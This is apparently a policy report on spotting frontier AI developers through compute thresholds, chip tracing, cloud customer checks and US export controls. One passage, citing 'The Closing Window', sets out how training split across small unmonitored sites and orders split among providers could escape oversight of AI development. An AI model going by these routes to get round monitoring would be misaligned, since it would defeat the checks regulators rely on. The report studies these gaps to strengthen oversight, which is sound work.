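The 10^25 threshold misses three of the seven developers on the capability list (43%). The training-compute list can't be used to test the threshold, because every developer on it passed the threshold by definition. A 10^26 threshold would miss at least the same three developers, and might also miss Google, since nobody outside the company has a firm figure for the training compute of its newer models.

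A higher threshold could miss even OpenAI's main product. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. GPT-5 used less than 10^26 FLOP if the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, but could have used more or less than that if the higher estimate is right.

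### Why less compute now goes further

Better methods are part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data reduce the compute needed to develop a model of a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two. Models that fall below a fixed threshold will therefore become more capable every year, even if no one tries to evade it.

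Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has changed the balance between pre-training and post-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers worked out how to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This allowed them to cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance, though the figure varies by benchmark. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one trained by the older method with $200 million of pre-training.

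Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, and this doesn't count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but DeepSeek's two V4 models show the effect on a smaller scale. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute and gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when given longer to reason, though it remains worse at recalling facts and at the hardest agent tasks. *Beyond Training* found no existing compute threshold that imposes duties based on computation at the time of use.

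With distillation, much of the computing happens in another developer's training run or in an earlier run by the same developer. This may help developers with few chips keep up, though how much is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in a September 2026 test by Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of attempts, against 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu's previous model had never done so. Zhipu is on the training-compute list anyway, so the indicator did not miss it, but the result shows that a large spending gap does not guarantee a large gap in dangerous capabilities.

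### Small models and the harms they can do

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND Corporation, covers models much further below the threshold. Puri took scores for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year.

The tenfold fall in size is a fall in the number of parameters, which determines what hardware can run a model. Training compute did not necessarily fall tenfold too, because a developer can train a small model on an enormous amount of text. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so most of these models were a long way from the frontier. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

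Puri then simulated the computing needed for a series of harmful campaigns, and estimated that ten older data-centre chips would be enough for any of them. The campaigns are mostly fraud and disinformation, including phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes. This is a good argument against relying on compute thresholds to prevent such harms. A threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch ordinary jobs, such as training a recommendation engine, which Puri found need more computing. The result matters less for identifying frontier developers, because running a voice-cloning scam on a downloaded model doesn't make someone a frontier developer.

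### Too many models above a fixed line

A fixed threshold also flags more and more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts this increase by taking the total computing available for AI, projected to grow about fourfold a year, and dividing it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run, the price of chips and the number of models released each year.

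| Threshold | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, 2030: conservative / median / aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 (103–306) | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 (45–148) | 61 / 235 / 528 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 a year (6–35) | 3 / 11 / 56 a year |

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while those in the last row are for a single year. Epoch's figures in that row are assumptions it used in its projection. Both forecasts are of the number of models, not the number of developers. They rely on a database of notable, publicly known models, so they leave out secret models and undercount small ones.

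A relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run, keeps the workload manageable and would have been more precise in mid-2025. The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP flagged 12 developers, 4 of which are on the capability list, giving a precision of 33%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody tested some of the other 8. The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a relative threshold at a tenth of that would have been about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have flagged Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, 4 of which are on the capability list, giving a precision of 80%. Both thresholds miss the same three developers on the list.

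However, Google only just qualifies, at 5.0 × 10^25, based on an estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023. A relative threshold depends on knowing the size of the largest run, and developers have become more secretive about that. One very large run would also remove several of the developer's competitors from the list, though they would be no less capable than before. A model that can help with a cyberattack remains dangerous after others have overtaken it, which is a reason to keep a fixed threshold as well.

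There is no consensus on where to set a fixed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name a threshold. They would ban training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and one would start regulating at 10^22 FLOP. That proposal would cover a large part of the industry, since Epoch AI had found at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

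### What counts as training compute

The results also depend on which compute a developer must count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and rarely more than 14%, and developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep recalculating the total. The second reason is weaker now. By September 2025, Epoch AI had cited an estimate that developers of reasoning models could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, though Epoch did not expect the pace to last much longer than a year.

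The EU's AI Act uses a broader measure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training (recital 111). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for discarded versions and for any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

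DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, the teacher model from which it learned. R1 is itself a further-trained version of V3, so each model was partly made from the other. One argument against narrow accounting is that it would encourage developers to move as much work as possible into whatever category is exempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions.

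For DeepSeek-V4, the choice of rule decides the outcome:

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | no |
| The same, plus 1% for post-training | 9.8 × 10^24 | no |
| The same, plus 14% for post-training | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes |
| Pre-training of V4-Pro and V4-Flash together | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes |

The 1% and 14% figures come from Heim and Koessler, not DeepSeek. In post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled them into one. A rule that counts the specialists' training compute might well put V4-Pro over the threshold.

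A developer that keeps training the same base model could pass 10^25 FLOP in total without ever doing a single run of that size. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens. The new training alone comes to about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and including the original run brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues would leave two kinds of compute out of a developer's total: compute used only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and compute behind open models and data that the developer gets free from others. The second kind is often impossible to trace, and everyone has access to those models and data anyway. They suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, to stop developers from publishing a half-finished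 model just to reset the count. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can replace machine-generated data with human-written data, which costs more but takes no computing. Itemised reports would let auditors check how a developer arrived at its total.

For finding capable organisations, the most useful measure is probably the broadest one, which counts all research computing and not only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu used most of their research computing for experiments and other work. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so an indicator based on final runs would have suggested that OpenAI was in decline, even though its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

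### How early the warning comes

Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute after its release, so the estimate gives no lead time. For some developers, the indicator also lags behind capability. Moonshot joined the capability list with a model from November 2025 but probably didn't pass 10^25 FLOP until K3 in July 2026, eight months later. DeepSeek had not clearly passed it by September 2026, 20 months after R1.

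A developer that reports a training run as soon as it finishes gives officials a little more time than one that waits until the model's release. Epoch AI assumes that companies do most of the computing for a model about three months before they release it. Reporting at the start adds the length of the run, which for GPT-4.5 was three to five and a half months. Smaller runs are much shorter. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days, and 100,000 would take just over three days.

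Reports are most useful when they cover planned training runs. Developers have to estimate a run's compute in advance to book chips and set a budget, so they could report the figure before training begins. Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in 2023, required companies to tell the US government about planned runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Where no such duty exists, or a developer ignores it, whoever supplies the chips is the only other party likely to know about a run in advance.

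## Tracing who owns or rents the chips

A developer has to secure chips before training a model, so tracing access to compute can identify a capable organisation months before its first frontier model exists. Evidence comes from chip makers' sales, company accounts, building permits, satellite images, power contracts and cloud companies' customer records. Most of it identifies who owns the chips or the building that houses them. Only the customer records, which outsiders cannot see, reliably show who is renting the chips.

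Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would match their combined peak speed. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3.

### Sales figures and company accounts

Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they ship. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number for the main designers, and most of its 90% intervals span roughly a factor of two. The estimates are strongest for NVIDIA and weakest for Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the NVIDIA estimate divides the company's reported revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price. NVIDIA's chief executive later said that 3 million Blackwell-generation chips had shipped outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate had been 2.54 million, about 15% lower.

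Industry totals don't show who bought the chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines NVIDIA's remarks to investors with analysts' estimates. It attributes about half of NVIDIA's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The other half is harder to trace, partly because NVIDIA often sells through server makers and distributors. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ownership data puts a significant minority of the world's AI computing under "Other", which includes dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. An unannounced developer with a few thousand chips would fall into this category. Researchers couldn't look for it there, but a government with the legal power to demand order books from chip and server makers could.

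Listed companies also publish their capital spending, but they don't separate AI chips from everything else, and Amazon's total includes warehouses, so the figures are more useful for checking other estimates. Epoch AI had put Meta's share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue at 11%, based on analysts' figures for 2024. At that share, NVIDIA purchases would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch raised its estimate to about 13%.

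Private companies seldom publish anything comparable until they go public. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending on research computing in the documents for their January 2026 Hong Kong listings. The Zhipu figures that Epoch AI used ended in mid-2025, by which time Zhipu had already trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Permits, satellite images and power contracts

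Data centre builders in the United States normally need local permits, including one for air quality because backup diesel generators pollute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, a permit file can include the address, the facility's owner, the number of buildings, and the number and capacity of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Many local governments put these files online, but in other places there may be nothing to find. Permits are issued early in a project, and plans can change afterwards. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of a site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

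Satellite images show what a company has actually built, and anyone can buy them. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI uses the type, number and size of these units to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, and expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Misidentifying the equipment leads to much larger errors. At the Wisconsin site, its analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

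Epoch AI now lists 96 data centres. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Obscure sites and those below 100 megawatts (MW) are the most likely to be missing. An earlier dataset was also skewed towards large sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on about 500 systems. They estimated that these made up only 10–20% of total capacity but included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Private firms hold more data. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

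Power contracts also provide evidence about these buildings. Utilities learn how much electricity a customer wants before the site opens, but the contracts are usually confidential. Some totals are made public, as when MISO, a US grid operator, reported large new loads in 2024. Estimating a site's computing power from its megawatts requires knowing which chips it uses. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's site at Horinger in northern China has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1,180. A developer can also avoid a large grid contract by generating its own power, though in the US its gas turbines would need an air-quality permit.

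### The estimate for Horinger

Horinger is an example of how these kinds of evidence fit together, and of how much uncertainty remains. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began with satellite images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That left four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment.

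Next they looked for signs that the buildings were operating. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicated that the blades were moving, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, puts the power of the computers in operation at 170 MW. This figure also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area.

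Outsiders could not see the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together come to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's total. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, which gave anyone tracking the site a long lead time of 20 months. The estimate also points to Huawei, which is on the training-compute list from mid-2025. But Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a diverse set of users, and satellite images can't show whether one of them is training a frontier model there.

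### The owner is often not the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
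| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The OpenAI figure rests on unusually good evidence. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using NVIDIA's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very close result, 1.64 million chips. The best power figure for Anthropic comes from a leaked memo by OpenAI, a competitor. No such evidence would exist for a developer that nobody has heard of.

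Tenants can also change without any construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A satellite image would look the same before and after. Renting a finished site also removes most of the advance notice that construction would have given observers.

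The two reference lists show how much the distinction matters. The five largest owners at the end of 2025 were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Only Google is on the capability list, so an indicator that flagged these five would have a miss rate of 86% and a precision of 20% (somewhat higher if Microsoft counts as able to build a frontier model). On the training-compute list, it would correctly flag Google and Meta but miss the other ten.

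Flagging the five users in the table gives much better results on the capability list, with a miss rate of 43% and a precision of 80%. But this comparison makes the indicator look better than it is, because Epoch AI picked developers it already considered leading. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI began with American companies, which it knew best. The three developers missing from the table (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot) are all Chinese.

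### Asking cloud companies about their customers

Cloud companies know whom they bill, so they could link chip owners to users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make them check their customers, roughly as banks do. Providers would verify the identity of customers who used more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold over time to catch frontier developers while leaving most customers alone. The scheme also allows finer control than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time.

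In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines, but only for foreign customers. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify those customers' identities and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty, in January 2025. The identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still argues that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar.

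Even a scheme that covered domestic customers would miss developers that own their chips, since they don't need to rent from a provider. Google, Meta and xAI are already well known, but an unannounced developer could avoid the checks by buying a few thousand chips. The scheme would also miss customers of foreign providers. ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. American customer checks would reveal only the part that American companies supply, and the US licensing rule of November 2026 on remote access covers only some of the rest.

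Developers could also stay under the threshold by splitting an order between several providers or placing it through affiliates. Each provider would then see only a small customer. To detect this, someone would have to combine the providers' records and know which companies are affiliated.

### How small a cluster matters

Customer checks need a threshold, and so does a search for data centres. It depends on how quickly a group of chips can complete a large run:

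$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{chips} \times \text{speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times 86{,}400}$$

Speed here is in operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the usual format until recently, performs 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP a day at 35% utilisation. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 334,000 chip-days, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes 3.34 million.

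| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334 | 3,340 | 1.5 MW |
| 3,700 | 90 | 903 | 5.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 33 | 334 | 15 MW |
| 37,000 | 9 | 90 | 54 MW |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 4 | 41 | 170 MW |
| 1.11 million (Colossus 2) | 0.3 | 3 | 946 MW |

The power figures in the top four rows assume actual H100s at 1,453 watts per chip, the value Epoch AI uses. Those in the last two rows are Epoch AI's estimates for the sites. The times assume that one run uses the whole cluster.

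If a run lasts three months, the smallest cluster worth tracking has about 3,700 H100s for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 37,000 for 10^26. A developer could halve either number by training for six months. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now do, would halve it again at the same utilisation, because the chip works twice as fast. But a developer also needs chips for experiments, which raises the total, so 3,700 is only a rough starting point.

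Clusters of this size are well below what satellites can reliably find. The smaller one draws about 5 MW and the larger about 54 MW. Epoch AI's list is weakest below 100 MW, yet a 100 MW site could hold 69,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks. Some capable developers need even less. Moonshot's pre-training run for Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,100 H100s could supply in three months.

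Lowering the threshold brings in many more organisations. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five largest owners held 71% of them. The remaining 5.8 million would be enough for at most about 160 owners with 37,000 each, or 1,600 with 3,700 each. The real numbers are lower because some of those owners have far more than the minimum, but most of the organisations with at least 3,700 would not be frontier developers.

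### Large clusters doing other work

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table above probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent it out. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI among others, probably owned more computing power than xAI at that time, and Oracle's AI chips mainly serve cloud customers. Mistakenly flagging a cloud company as a developer is still useful, because the company can identify who rents its chips.

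Recommendation systems are harder to distinguish from frontier AI. The software that chooses posts for an Instagram feed now includes large models with the same basic design as chatbots, and it runs on the same chips. According to outside estimates, Meta's computing was split about equally between recommendations and frontier AI in mid-2025. A company with a large feed and no interest in frontier models could own as many chips as a company that builds them.

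Scientific computing used to be the biggest source of confusion. In January 2019 the leading system in Pilz and colleagues' data was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 NVIDIA chips. They note that such early systems mainly served scientific research, not large training runs. By 2025 companies held about 80% of the capacity in their data, so scientific computing now causes less confusion, though US national laboratories still run large clusters.

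A cluster may also be used only to answer users' questions. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia but has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). An indicator based on chip numbers would correctly flag DeepSeek as capable, but it would be counting chips that DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to use for training.

### Scattered chips

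Developers often don't disclose which chips they trained their models on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. DeepSeek, for example, had not mentioned Huawei chips in its model cards or technical reports, despite wide reporting that it trained on them. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

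Training spread across several sites would be even harder to detect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes it as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Suppose a developer uses ten sites with 3,700 H100s each. If the connections between sites don't slow training, the developer reaches 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If they halve the speed, it takes 180 days. Each site draws about 5 MW, and a rule that covered clusters of more than 10,000 chips would apply to none of them.

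Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, which would make monitoring more intrusive. Internet providers could look for the data traffic between sites, though a competent developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for the sites directly. These ideas assume that governments have banned large training runs and that developers have a strong reason to hide. A duty to register gives developers much less reason to accept the slower training that comes with using several sites. But Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may spread training out anyway, because no single location can supply enough power.

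Counting chips by organisation instead of by site would deal with part of the problem. The developer with ten small sites has 37,000 chips in total, and an agency could find them all by adding up the developer's purchases and rentals. The agency would need records from every seller and provider, and would need to identify the developer behind each name on them.

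## What export controls show about naming the right organisations

Chip sellers already have to find out who is behind a customer's name, because export law makes them answerable for where some of their goods end up. Since 1997, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the names of foreign organisations it considers dangerous. It also restricts exports based on the goods' performance, their use and who owns the buyer. Each method misses some organisations and catches others by mistake.

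### Restricting chips instead of customers

The simplest method doesn't require naming any organisations. BIS sets technical limits, and anyone who wants to send a product above them to certain countries must get a licence. In October 2022 it restricted AI chips based on their arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. As ChinaTalk describes, NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They roughly matched the A100 and H100 at arithmetic, but their slower connections kept them outside the rule. BIS restricted them too a year later. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model that put it on the capability list, on 2,048 H800s.

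A limit on chip performance also burdens harmless buyers, since a Chinese hospital needs the same licence as DeepSeek. And governments can change the limit for reasons unrelated to the buyer. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that new licensing in January 2026 reopened a way for NVIDIA to sell the H200 to China. The H200 is a better chip than the H800, and the Chinese companies that wanted it were no less capable than before.

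Smugglers get around performance limits altogether. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Using other reports as well, it estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

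A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts all smuggling up to the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 45% of the median. The other 360,000 would be enough for nearly 100 clusters of 3,700 H100s, each able to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three months.

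Trade statistics give an independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently.

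Researchers cannot calculate a miss rate for the controls from these estimates alone. They would also need to know how many restricted chips Chinese buyers wanted, including purchases that the controls blocked or discouraged, but there is no record of the discouraged purchases.

### Listing organisations by name

The Entity List is the best-known US export-control list. A committee of government departments decides which organisations to add, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes their names. Exporters then need a licence to send a listed organisation the goods its entry covers, which are often all goods subject to US export law. Exporters check their customers against the list, usually with software.

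BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains that the law allows the government to make such changes without prior notice or public comment, which lets it act quickly. An organisation may therefore learn that it is on the list at the same time as everyone else.

The Entity List is a poor guide to which Chinese organisations can build frontier AI. In November 2025 it included Huawei and Zhipu, but not ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. It had only two of the six Chinese developers on the two reference lists, and none of the three on the capability list. This is a harsh test, because the legal standard for listing is a threat to US national security or foreign policy, which a highly capable company may not meet. Still, a regulator could not use the list as a ready-made register of frontier developers.

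Listing an organisation doesn't necessarily stop it from releasing new models. BIS added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, and Zhipu has kept releasing them since, most recently GLM-5.4 in November 2026.

A list of names also goes out of date when a company sets up a new subsidiary or works through somebody else. A photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A supplier that checked only Speedmatrix's name would not have found the link to Alibaba.

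### Extending a listing to affiliates

BIS tried to solve the subsidiary problem in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. BIS doesn't have to find and name each subsidiary, but exporters must research who owns their customers.

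Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip-design firm and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so the rule covers the firm even if neither owner controls it alone. If the firm owns half of a data-centre operator, the rule covers the operator as well. But if one of the owners sells a 6% stake in the firm, their combined share falls to 49% and the rule no longer covers either company, although both are probably run much as before. The rule also misses a company that a listed organisation controls by contract or through a friendly shareholder.

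The rule is not in force. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. Until then, an exporter does not need a licence to supply an unlisted subsidiary merely because of who owns it, though the exporter should still treat the connection as a reason to ask questions. Six weeks was too short to tell how many subsidiaries the rule would have caught or how many harmless ones it would have cut off.

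### Mistaken listings and false matches

Export licence approval rates don't measure false alarms on the Entity List, because officials can approve a sale to an organisation that belongs on the list. When exporters applied to supply Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 69% of the applications it decided, according to figures that a congressional committee released. For SMIC, a Chinese chip maker, it approved more than 90%. Officials may think an organisation dangerous and still see no harm in letting it buy an ordinary component. Exporters also have little reason to apply for sales they expect officials to refuse, which raises the approval rate.

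Removals are hard to interpret too. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that one Chinese entity came off the list in November 2025, and that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, received BIS approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action. A removal may mean that the original listing was wrong, that the company has since changed its behaviour, or that the two governments made a deal. Few removals could mean either that the list is accurate or that getting off it is difficult. BIS estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare, which is little work for a large company, but this doesn't include the business a company loses while it waits.

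Court decisions are clearer evidence because a judge examines the government's reasons. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of Chinese military companies, which barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included an award from the Chinese government to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A federal judge found this inadequate and blocked the ban that March, and the department dropped the designation in May. The case is a warning against using interest in a technology as evidence of danger. But most companies on such lists never go to court, so a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from court reversals.

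Even when every name on a list is correct, screening can flag the wrong customer. The US Supreme Court described an extreme example in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold an alert that warned businesses when a customer might be on a Treasury list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such an alert in their files, including Ramirez, whom a car dealer had refused to sell to. Checking dates of birth would have cleared many of them.

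Company names cause similar trouble, especially Chinese ones, because different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Software that accepts near matches catches more disguised or misspelt names but also produces more false matches, so a seller's error rate depends on the software's settings as well as on the list. Company registration numbers and addresses would prevent many false matches, but neither would help with a subsidiary that nobody has connected to its parent.

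### Rules on end use

A catch-all rule covers buyers who aren't on any list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods are for a prohibited use, such as making chemical weapons, even if those goods wouldn't normally need one. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the rule by deliberately avoiding questions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how authorities expect data centres, their suppliers and their customers to investigate the risks of each deal.

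Exporters see only part of what their customers do, which is a weakness of export controls. A chip seller may be unable to tell whether a new data-centre company with plausible documents plans to serve local banks or a hidden AI developer.

Catch-all rules also left out developers that rented chips. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years, providing cloud computing had not counted as an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it could not legally have imported. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used around 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models at other sites in South-East Asia, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted technology through the cloud.

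### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule combines several of the older methods.

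Anyone supplying advanced AI chips, or moving them later, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement also applies if a data centre begins serving such customers after it has received the chips. According to the law firm's summary, computing provided "to or for" these companies counts, which would seem to cover an arrangement like the one reported between Speedmatrix and Alibaba.

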